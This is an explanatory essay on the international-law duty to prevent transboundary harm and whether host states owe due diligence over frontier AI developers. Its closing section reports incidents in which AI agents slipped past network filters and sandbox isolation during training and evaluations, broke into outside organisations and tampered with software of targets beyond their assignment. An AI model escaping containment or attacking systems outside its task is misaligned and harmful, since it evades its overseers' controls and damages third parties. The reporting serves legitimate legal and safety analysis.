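# The no-harm rule of international law and frontier AI development

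## The no-harm rule and the cases that made it

The no-harm rule, which courts also call the duty to prevent significant harm, is an unwritten duty in international law. It requires a state to use due diligence, the care that a responsible government would take in the circumstances, to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule grew out of disputes over smelter fumes, naval mines and river water, and most of its modern practice concerns the environment.

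Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the work of training, testing and releasing them, may become a new subject for the no-harm rule. Companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, build nearly all such models, but a serious failure could hurt people anywhere. Suppose a model trained in California helps a criminal group shut down hospitals in Kenya. Kenya had no say in how carefully the developer tested or guarded the model, while the United States government could have intervened and perhaps did not. In legal terms, the United States is the state of origin and Kenya is the affected state. No court has ruled on whether the state of origin owes the affected state a duty of care in such a case, so anyone who wants an answer has to argue from cases about quite different things.

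### Unwritten law

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, customary international law also binds states that have signed nothing. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. This belief is called *opinio juris*, and without it, a practice that states follow out of courtesy or convenience is not custom.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, also lists "general principles of law" as a source. Some writers rely on these principles where there is too little practice or belief to establish custom. Mbengue and McGarry do so for the idea that developed states should take the lead on global environmental problems. They argue that the evidence may not suffice for custom, but that states have used the idea as a general principle in drafting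 climate treaties. The duty to prevent harm can rest on either basis. Gervasi and Duvic Paoli, in *Harm to the Global Commons on Trial*, examine it both as a customary obligation of due diligence and as a general principle. The choice matters most when someone wants to apply the rule to a field that still has little state practice, such as AI.

An ICJ judgment binds only the parties to the case, and an advisory opinion, which the Court gives when a UN body asks it a legal question, binds nobody. But custom has no official text, so judges' statements of it are often the best available, and governments argue from them much as they would from a statute.

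### Fumes over the Columbia River

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, processed zinc and lead about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the river valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In a convention signed at Ottawa in 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators: an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

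The arbitrators gave two awards, both printed in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 they granted $78,000 for the years from 1932 to October 1937, $16,000 of it for timberland and the rest for other land. They refused to compensate shopkeepers who had lost trade because the fumes had impoverished their customers, as they considered that loss too remote. They also rejected the United States' claim for the cost of its own investigations, which it had sought as damages for a violation of its sovereignty.

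In the famous passage of the 1941 award, the arbitrators held that a state may not injure another state with fumes from its territory, or let anyone else there do so. They attached two conditions: the matter must be "of serious consequence", and the state that complains must prove its injury with "clear and convincing evidence". The arbitrators had looked for an international decision on air or water pollution and found none, so they borrowed from United States Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. Both conditions echo those decisions, including the one that rejected New York's attempt to stop New Jersey's sewage plans.

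After three years of experiments with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders, the tribunal set operating rules for the smelter that capped its hourly sulphur emissions by season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. If a recorder between the plant and the border showed 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, with the wind unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its sulphur emissions by four tons an hour, or shut down if the air was too still. Damage that occurred despite full compliance would still require an indemnity, once the two governments had arranged how to settle such claims. In that respect the award went further than the modern rule, because even a carefully run smelter would have had to pay.

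The case provides weaker support for a worldwide rule than its fame suggests. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the convention that preceded the arbitration, so the case did not test whether the law would have bound an unwilling state. The convention also required the arbitrators to apply American law alongside international law. Their holding concerns fumes, and for the wider duty they quoted a 1928 American textbook in which Clyde Eagleton wrote that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. Canada did not dispute the principle. The arbitrators thought the difficulty was deciding what counts as an injurious act, and they illustrated it with a Swiss case. The canton of Soleure had won an order against a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia that endangered its territory. Argovia planned safety works, but Soleure insisted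 on the removal of all danger. The Swiss court let the shooting resume once the works were done, reasoning that a range near a cantonal border needed no more precautions than one in the interior.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, along a lane that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* went to tow her and struck another. Britain counted forty-four dead in its pleadings, reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949); the Court's unofficial summary gives forty-five. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut twenty-two moored mines in the same lane.

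Nobody established who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak for so grave a charge. The case then depended on whether Albania had known about the mines. The Court held that control of territory does not in itself prove knowledge of what happens there, nor does it shift the burden of proof. But a victim state cannot gather evidence inside another state's borders, so it may rely more freely on inference.

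The inferences here were strong. Albania had been guarding the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours within view of Albanian look-out posts. When the Court's experts had a small, blacked-out ship pass one of the posts on a moonless night, the observers both heard and saw it. The Court found Albania responsible for the explosions by eleven votes to five.

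Albania had a duty to announce the minefield to shipping and warn the approaching squadron, but it did neither. It had time to warn the squadron even if the mines had been laid only the night before. The judges based this duty on general principles, including every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. The 1907 treaty on mines did not apply because it covered only wartime. The judges also ruled unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines in November, which Albania had expressly refused to allow (International Court of Justice, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). They rejected Britain's plea that it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it.

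The judgment has two limits when applied to AI. Albania's counsel conceded that the country would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time, so the parties never argued over the duty itself. Knowing about a live minefield is also very different from knowing that a lawful business might one day do damage. However, the harm was to ships and sailors, not to the environment, which gives some support to those who would apply the rule more widely.

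### From declarations to custom

Governments adopted the next version of the rule in a declaration at a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972. Under Principle 21 of that declaration, states may exploit their own resources under their own policies, but they must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 repeats this almost word for word. The principle is broader than the rule in the two early cases because it covers any activity, not just those that produce fumes, and does not contain the word "knowingly", but it is narrower because it protects only the environment.

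Neither declaration is a treaty. In 1996 the ICJ announced that the obligation was binding law, in an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. The Court wrote that the general obligation to respect the environment of other states is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". It stated this in one sentence and did not survey state practice. Lawyers have relied on that sentence ever since, and few governments contest it on pollution.

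Meanwhile, the International Law Commission, a body of experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, was drafting a more detailed text. It had taken up the subject in 1978 under the heading of harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the topic from 1997 to 2006, recounts this history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. His predecessor Robert Quentin-Baxter had warned that "no simple formula" could reconcile one state's freedom to act with another's freedom from harm, but he saw one constant in state practice, which was that a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it.

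The resulting Prevention Articles of 2001 require the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk of it. They also require it to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks and notify the states in danger. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, which is a lower bar than the "serious consequence" of the Trail award. The General Assembly took note of the articles but no treaty followed, so each article binds states only so far as it reflects custom. Courts and scholars accept some articles as custom more readily than others.

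### A pulp mill on a shared river

In 2010 the ICJ had the chance to apply the rule to an ordinary factory. The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, obliges each country to tell a joint river commission about works that might significantly harm the other. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank, one in 2003 and one in February 2005. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes the mill that began operating in November 2007 as among the largest in the world.

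The International Court of Justice (2010) ruled against Uruguay on procedure because it had issued the first environmental permits without informing the commission, and had sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after granting the permits. The companies had given the commission some information about their plans, but the court held that this could not replace information from the government itself. It also held that Uruguay could not defend itself by saying it had followed its own domestic law.

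Uruguay won on the substance. The Court found no conclusive evidence that the government had failed to exercise due diligence or that the mill's discharges had harmed the river. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) records votes of thirteen to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations and eleven to three that it had not breached its substantive ones. Argentina asked for the mill to be dismantled and for compensation. The judges refused both. They considered their declaration of the procedural breach sufficient satisfaction, and the mill kept operating.

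The Court could decide only claims under the 1975 treaty, so both findings concern that treaty. But one paragraph of the judgment goes further and has become a standard citation for the no-harm rule. It describes prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state must exercise in its territory, quotes the Corfu Channel judgment, and concludes that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities there that cause significant damage to another state's environment. Corfu Channel concerned a government that kept quiet about a minefield. The paragraph moves from that case to a general duty to prevent environmental damage with only the word "thus", and it does not cite Trail Smelter.

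*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* objects that the majority chose not to discuss general principles of law, though both parties had invoked them. The relation between the procedural duties and the duty to prevent harm has not become clearer since. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, finds the ICJ's decisions on that point hard to reconcile.

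### Three advisory opinions

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on the duties of a state that sponsors a private company to mine the deep seabed. The chamber said that the state's duty to "ensure" that the company obeys the rules is one of due diligence, and that a breach by the company does not automatically make the state liable. No other opinion comes as close to the position of a government with a private AI developer in its territory, though a state that sponsors seabed mining has agreed to supervise the company under a treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

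The full tribunal followed in May 2024 with an opinion for a group of small island states. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as pollution of the sea and held that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it, again with due diligence. Both opinions are non-binding and interpret a convention that the United States has never joined.

The ICJ's climate opinion of 23 July 2025 does not have that gap. The General Assembly had asked what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. In its answer, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court lists the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as customary law and applies it to the climate system, with due diligence as the standard. The duty exists separately from the climate treaties, so states outside them still owe it. The opinion is not binding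 either, but it is the ICJ's fullest recent account of the rule, and a government that denied the duty altogether would now have to explain why the Court was wrong. A government could much more easily deny that the duty covers AI, because the whole opinion is about the environment.

### What the state itself did wrong

Due diligence is a duty of conduct. Suppose two governments each host a company whose model causes the same damage abroad. If one inspected the company, acted on warnings and enforced its own rules, while the other ignored several reports of the danger, only the second is in breach. Under a duty of result, the outcome alone determines whether a state has complied. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, requires each party to prepare and submit a national climate plan, and a party that submits none has failed to comply, however hard its officials tried. The ICJ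 noted in its climate opinion that the two kinds of duty cannot always be strictly separated, and Trail Smelter, where an indemnity was due even if the plant had obeyed every limit, is closer to a duty of result. The later cases treat the duty as one of conduct. How much care a government must take is harder to determine and varies with the danger.

A reader might still wonder why a government should answer for a private company at all. International law does hold a state responsible in general only for its own acts. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating someone else's conduct as the state's, and the conditions are tight: the company must, for instance, exercise governmental authority or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A commercial AI developer that trains a model for its customers would ordinarily meet none of them. (A model that a defence ministry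 builds and runs itself would be another matter.)

The no-harm rule does not require private activity to be attributed to the state, because the wrong is what the government failed to do about it. Corfu Channel is the clearest example. The minelayers were unknown, so their conduct could not be attributed to anyone, but Albania was still responsible for its own failure to warn. The Trail award is less clear. The arbitrators declared Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which sounds like attribution, but they described the Canadian government's duty as ensuring that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's own obligations.

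An affected state would therefore have to show what the US or Chinese government should have done and did not do, but not that the government had directed the developer's work. The government and the company would hold much of the evidence. If the government had taken proper care, the affected state would have no claim under this rule, however bad the damage. The International Law Commission, which saw this problem, separated compensation from prevention in 1992 and returned to compensation in 2006 with principles for sharing such losses. Pemmaraju reports that the General Assembly again took note of the Commission's work.

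## Whether a rule from environmental law reaches AI

Lawyers disagree about whether the no-harm rule covers AI. If it does not, any claim against a host government under the rule would fail at the outset. On the general reading, a state must take care that no activity in its territory significantly harms other states, and pollution is only the example that courts have developed most fully. On the field-specific reading, the duty exists only in fields where states have accepted it, chiefly the environment, so extending it to AI would require state practice and *opinio juris* specific to AI.

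Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, observes that the ICJ, in its 2025 climate opinion, placed the environmental duty within the principle from Corfu Channel but did not say whether a broader obligation protects states against other kinds of harm. The International Law Commission appointed her in 2025 to lead its new work on due diligence, so she will have to propose an answer.

The argument for the general reading runs in four steps:

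1. In Corfu Channel the ICJ described a duty to protect the rights of other states, and the environment did not come into it.
2. That duty follows from sovereign equality. Each state controls its own territory to the exclusion of the others, so each must stop people from using that territory against the others.
3. General rules of international law apply to new technologies unless states exclude them.
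4. States have not excluded AI, so a state that hosts an AI developer owes the duty.

### The rights of other states

The wording of Corfu Channel favours the general reading. The Court based Albania's duty to warn on considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation concerning the use of its territory. Kenny (2023), who argues at length against the general reading in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, says the duty came from the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a state's coastal waters peacefully. That right certainly mattered to the outcome, but the Court listed the obligation about territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication, and Kenny's account makes that obligation redundant.

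His argument from the phrase "contrary to the rights of other States" is stronger. Quoting the international lawyer Sarah Heathcote, he argues that one state owes another diligence only where the other has an established right. An affected state would therefore have to name the right that the AI harm infringed. If criminals used a Californian model to shut down Kenyan hospitals, Kenya could point to its sovereignty over its territory, although some governments deny that sovereignty is by itself a rule that a cyber operation can breach. A country whose call centres lost their customers to American AI services would struggle to name any right that had been infringed.

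The link to sovereignty is older than environmental law. In a 2025 talk to European governments' legal advisers, *Due Diligence in International Law*, Ridings traced it to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, in which the arbitrator Max Huber wrote that territorial sovereignty brings a duty to protect the rights of other states. The Alabama Claims arbitration of 1872 concerned Britain's failure, as a neutral in the American Civil War, to stop private shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy. Tribunals also applied due diligence to the protection of foreigners and diplomats. In her 2024 proposal to the Commission, *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings concludes that courts drew the duty from the idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that harm the rights and interests of others. On this account, the environmental rule is a refinement of an older,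 general duty.

Kenny answers that each of those cases rested on a specific rule. An 1871 treaty set the standard in the Alabama case, and a body of law covered foreigners and envoys. He thinks Huber's sentence and others like it describe what sovereignty means and imply no duty in a particular case. This objection has some force, because the host state can also invoke its own sovereignty to defend its right to decide how to regulate its industries. Sovereign equality is a reason for some duty of care between states, but it cannot settle which harms count or how much care is due.

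### Old rules and new technologies

States broadly agree that international law covers what they do with computers. A UN group of experts from 25 governments confirmed this in three consensus reports. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias, two international lawyers whose 2021 article Kenny quotes at length, go further and argue that all international law applies to cyberspace unless states have made a special rule to the contrary. Anyone who accepts their argument has little reason to think it doesn't also apply to AI.

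The principle is sound, but it leaves open how general the no-harm rule is. If an AI data centre's gas turbines polluted the air of a neighbouring country, the rule would apply on any reading. But if the rule is confined to environmental harm, it covers any new technology that pollutes and not one that breaks into hospital computers. Scholars apply the rule to solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, although states have made no treaty for it, so novelty is no obstacle. But the particles would do their damage through the atmosphere and the climate, which the rule already protects, so this example does not show that the rule extends beyond environmental harm.

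The ICJ's climate opinion takes the rule further than the Court's earlier judgments on it, which all concerned environmental effects across a border, as Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. Shmakova (2025), in *State Positions within the ICJ Advisory Proceedings*, reviewed the governments' pleadings and found that Australia, Canada, China, India, the United Kingdom, the United States and others had resisted applying the rule to the climate. They said the duty had developed between neighbouring states, for cases with an identifiable source and identifiable damage. Most states disagreed, and so did the Court, which held that the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm".

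The climate opinion greatly weakens the geographic objection to applying the rule to AI, for example that California and Kenya share no river or border. The objecting states' argument would also be weaker for AI than it might have been for greenhouse gases, because when one company's model breaks into one foreign network, investigators may well find both the source and the damage. The opinion does not remove the objection that damage to a computer network is not environmental harm.

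A month later the Institute of International Law, a learned society whose resolutions are not binding, restated the duty for areas that belong to no state. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The Institute described the duty as part of general international law and as an obligation *erga omnes*, meaning that states owe it to the international community as a whole and any state may invoke a breach. It also counted a low probability of disaster as a risk, which people worried about AI will welcome. But it defined the environment as natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals, so the resolution does not directly support a claim about damaged software or stolen data.

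### The case for leaving the rule where it is

The opposing argument begins with the premise that customary law rests on the consent of states. Governments could argue about the environmental duty's threshold, procedures and cost while it developed over several decades. A court that applied the duty to AI by relying on an abstract idea like sovereignty would bind governments to something they had never agreed to. The environmental cases show only that states accepted an environmental rule, so they cannot establish consent to a rule for AI.

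Supporters of this view rely on the ICJ's 2007 judgment on whether Serbia had failed to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The Court wrote that duties to prevent vary with the instrument and the acts concerned, and that it was not laying down general case law for all of them. Kenny reads this as an explicit warning against moving due diligence from one field to another. The Court was more guarded in the next sentence, which Moynihan (2023) quotes in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*. It declined to decide whether a general obligation exists apart from the texts on specific fields. That leaves the question open, which still favours the host state, because whoever relies on a custom has to show that it exists.

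Kenny's best evidence comes from fields where states have chosen not to bind themselves. When one country supervises its banks badly, the resulting crisis can ruin others, yet only non-binding standards govern how it should prevent a collapse. Campaigners have also worked for decades to make non-binding standards on business and human rights binding, which would make little sense if a general duty already covered everything private companies do. A defender of the general reading can answer that the duty protects legal rights, and that people who lose money in a foreign banking crisis have usually had no legal right breached. But that answer also excludes much of the economic harm from AI from the rule.

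Kenny fears that a broad duty without agreed content would let powerful states decide for themselves what diligence requires, and might weaken stricter rules in existing treaties. With AI, the governments that know most about frontier models are also the ones whose conduct the duty would govern. These concerns are a good reason to spell out what the duty requires, but they do not show that no duty exists.

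### Cyberspace as a test

Cyber operations are the closest test, since private people use software in one country to do non-environmental harm in another, and governments have debated for more than ten years whether the state whose territory is used owes a duty of care. In 2015 the UN experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts that use information technology. They borrowed from Corfu Channel but wrote "should" and classed the sentence as a voluntary norm. In 2021 they explained that a state that knows of such an act, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable steps to stop it. That year, a separate UN working group open to every state could not agree on even a non-binding sentence about due diligence for its own report.

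Kenny believes this nearly settles the matter, because governments spent years choosing their words and called the norm voluntary. But the 2021 report also says that the norms sit alongside existing international law, and a voluntary norm can restate a duty that already binds states. New Zealand doubts that the duty exists but describes the question as unsettled. The reports show that governments could not agree on a binding rule, but they don't show that every government rejected one.

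By 2023, Moynihan counted more than 25 governments that had publicly referred to due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. The table gives the main positions that she and Kenny report from that year.

| State | Position on a binding duty in cyberspace |
|---|---|
| Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland | Accept it |
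| Argentina | Denies it |
| Israel | No binding rule at this point |
| United States | Has not identified the practice and *opinio juris* for a general obligation |
| United Kingdom | Not yet enough practice for a specific customary rule |
| New Zealand | Not yet convinced; any duty should require actual knowledge |
| Canada | Has reserved its position |

Most of the states that accept the duty cite Corfu Channel. Moynihan found that only Costa Rica and Norway also invoke the duty to prevent transboundary harm, so states mainly support a principle about the misuse of territory, with little support for extending pollution law. The legal basis affects what an affected state could ask for. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by experts under the auspices of a NATO-affiliated centre, treats the duty as binding but limits it to stopping harmful operations. On that view, a government would have to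 act once it learned that someone was using a model to attack another country, but it would not have to check the model before release. Coco and Dias want states to do more, including passing laws against serious cyber harm and having the technical means to detect it.

Much of Kenny's article argues against the idea that due diligence is a free-standing duty that covers everything a state does. Coco and Dias can accept this, because they say that states already have a patchwork of duties, each with its own standard of care: the Corfu Channel duty, the no-harm rule, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Kenny replies that the patchwork has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that the first two apply beyond their original fields. He calls the binding duty *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to become, but accepts that the growing number of supportive statements may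 be the start of a new custom.

Governments' actions support that custom less than their statements do. Kenny knows of no case in which a state dealt with a cyber threat from its territory because it thought the law required it to. He also points out that the United States and the United Kingdom carry out cyber operations on foreign systems, as do even France and the Netherlands, which accept the duty. These operations are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a state that hacks abroad may still believe that it must restrain private hackers at home. Moynihan's example is more telling. Leaked documents suggest that states sometimes see malicious activity and could act against it, but choose not to, to avoid revealing what they can detect.

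The United States has spoken differently when it was the victim. In 2021 a criminal group based in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this". American officials also hold, as a matter of policy, that a state should take reasonable steps to address harmful activity on its territory once it has been notified. These positions do not amount to *opinio juris*, but they would make it awkward for the United States to argue that a foreign government could expect nothing from it after attackers used an American model against that government's hospitals.

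To recognize a new customary rule, the ICJ has required state practice that is extensive and virtually uniform, and that includes the states whose interests are specially affected. Practice on cyberspace does not meet that test, because some 25 mostly European governments are on one side and several major cyber powers are on the other. A cyber-specific custom is therefore hard to establish, and one specific to AI would be harder still, as governments have had less time to take positions. An affected state would do better to argue that the rule in Corfu Channel already binds every state, so no new custom is needed.

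Some of the objections to a cyber duty are weaker for AI. Governments worry about a cyber duty partly because internet traffic crosses dozens of countries in seconds, and a duty to monitor it all could give authoritarian states an excuse for surveillance. Supervising the few companies that train frontier models is a smaller job, and officials can do it without reading the public's messages. But AI is harder in another respect, because the cyber norm concerns wrongful acts already under way, while a company training a model is doing lawful business and may not have harmed anyone.

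### The debate in 2026

The disagreement has continued since those positions appeared. Digital Watch reported that in the closing talks of the UN working group's five-year process, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the draft text did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. In June 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research reported in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* that states still differed over whether the duty binds them, what conduct and knowledge it requires, and how serious the harm must be.

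The International Law Commission is the body most likely to provide a clearer answer. It took up the subject of due diligence in 2025 and received Ridings's first report in 2026, according to its guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*. In the debate on that report, Oyarzábal warned members against treating environmental practice as a template for every other field (*Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, 2026). He noted that several states in the climate proceedings had wanted a duty that went beyond environmental harm. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the duty to prevent environmental harm as a more detailed version for one field, with its own threshold and impact assessments.

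If the Commission took this course, a state that hosts AI developers could owe a general duty of care without owing every duty in the Prevention Articles. An affected state would have a legal basis for complaint, but it would have to make new arguments about thresholds, assessments and warnings. Ridings has asked states for examples of their practice, and the UN General Assembly's legal committee is due to begin discussing her first report on 26 October 2026.

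### How firmly writers apply the duty to AI

Writers on AI seldom argue this point in full. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has published a policy brief on the global governance of AI agents, wrote in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The qualifier "arguably" fairly reflects the state of the law. The Partnership describes the duty as covering malfunction as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states. It also concedes that state responsibility usually concerns foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably.

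Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, are much more confident that states must act against the risk of human extinction from AI, but they argue from precaution and the right to life. Their conclusion could be correct even if the no-harm rule covered only environmental harm, so it lends little support to reading the rule more broadly.

By October 2026 lawyers had actual incidents to discuss. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) lists several in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems. She asks what would follow if a state's own defensive AI did the same to another country without its operators' knowledge. She assumes that states must respect one another's sovereignty, and leaves aside the dispute over whether customary international law contains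 such an obligation. Because the government in her example uses the system itself, a claim against it would not depend on the no-harm rule in the way that a claim about a private developer would.

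## Whether training frontier AI is a hazardous activity

Even if the no-harm rule covers AI, a host state has no duty under it unless an activity in its territory carries a risk of significant harm abroad. The Prevention Articles give the fullest definition of such an activity. The ICJ quoted the commentary on them in its climate opinion, and an affected state would probably start from them.

### A lawful activity in a state's territory

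The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that risk causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. The requirement of physical consequences raises separate difficulties for harm done through software.

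No general rule of international law forbids a company to train a large model, so frontier AI easily counts as lawful. The Commission wanted a state in danger to be able to demand precautions without having to argue that the activity was illegal. This approach also benefits developers, because the activity remains lawful even if the government neglects prevention, and the state in danger has a right to be consulted but no veto.

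When an American company trains its model in Virginia, the United States clearly has jurisdiction, because the commentary treats territory as conclusive evidence of it. The case is harder when the company rents a data centre in another country, because that country is a state of origin and the United States may be one too. The territorial state takes priority where jurisdictions compete, but states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply, and act jointly where appropriate.

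The country with the data centre may know little about what the computers are doing. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries raised a similar complaint during the drafting. After the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide, they did not want to be held responsible for risks that a foreign multinational managed and they could not assess.

Article 2 covers harm to persons, property or the environment, whether or not the two states share a border. Harm to a patient in a Kenyan hospital therefore fits this part of the definition, as does pollution of a river.

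### Why the Commission refused to make a list

The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities that states could amend later, but decided against it. Some treaties have such lists. The convention on environmental impact assessment across borders, for instance, names oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that enrich nuclear fuel. The Commission thought that a general list would be incomplete and that new technology would soon make it obsolete. It also reasoned that, apart from a few ultrahazardous activities such as nuclear power, the risk depends mostly on how, where and for what purpose someone carries out the activity.

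A host state therefore cannot avoid the articles by arguing that nobody mentioned AI in 2001. But an affected state has to do more than assert that AI is hazardous. It has to show what a particular developer was doing and how that could have hurt people abroad.

### Probability and magnitude together

Under Article 2, the risk of causing significant transboundary harm includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The test combines how likely an accident is with how much damage it would do. A very low probability of merely significant harm is not enough, because otherwise governments would owe precautions for virtually everything their citizens do.

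The table uses invented figures for three activities. Its fourth column multiplies probability by damage, one simple way to combine them, though the articles prescribe no formula.

| Invented activity | Chance of an accident in a year | Damage abroad if it happens | Chance × damage | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | 60% | $20 million | $12 million | Yes: significant harm is likely |
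| Nuclear reactor | 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million | Yes: disaster is unlikely but possible |
| Chemical warehouse | 0.1% | $20 million | $20,000 | No: significant harm is very unlikely |

These cases are easy because the numbers are so far apart. If the warehouse had a 5% chance of an accident, it would be unclear from the text whether it qualified. It would also be unclear for a reactor with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, whose expected damage would be only $500,000. The articles also don't specify the period over which to measure the probability, and a yearly chance of 0.1% grows to about 3% over thirty years.

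The definition of risk was once narrower. In the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), risk "encompasses" a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of other significant harm, which could be read as a complete list. The 2001 text uses "includes" instead. According to its commentary, the Commission wanted to cover a spectrum of risks, so a moderate chance of very serious harm can also qualify. The 1996 draft also contained a bracketed option to cover activities that carried no such risk but caused harm anyway. The Commission dropped that option in 1998, so harm alone does not prove that an activity was hazardous. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time, so a developer's sincere belief that its model was safe is not decisive.

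In its 2025 climate opinion (United Nations text), the ICJ likewise combined the "probability or foreseeability" of harm with its severity. The wording comes from the law of the sea tribunal's 2024 opinion, and Brunnée notes that the Court aligned itself with that opinion. The wording sets no numerical cut-off either. But "foreseeability" could matter for AI, because evaluators can often describe how a model would cause harm but not how likely that is. The Court added that states must consider risks that current activities might pose in the long term, though it was writing about environmental harm.

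Frontier AI has no accident statistics like those insurers have for factories. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the probability and severity of AI risks as indeterminate. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Opinions about a whole century are of little help to a government deciding whether next month's training run is dangerous. Evidence about particular models and what companies do with them is more useful.

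### From the training run to a stolen model

Training once consisted mostly of adjusting a model's parameters until it predicted text well. Developers now also have models practise tasks with software tools, so a model in training can act on other computers if the barriers around it fail. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and OpenAI stopped the run. Querying a chatbot is not significant harm, but a more aggressive agent might have used the same opening to attack a system abroad. A run sealed off from every network could harm people abroad only through what happens after it ends.

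The clearest evidence comes from testing and internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for users around the world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package from one of these evaluations ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

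The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These percentages don't measure the odds of a real attack, because the targets were simulated and the filters were off. But together with the July incidents, they suggest that intrusions during testing are no longer improbable for the most capable models. The size of the harm is less clear, and a breach that the victim repairs in an afternoon may not count as significant harm.

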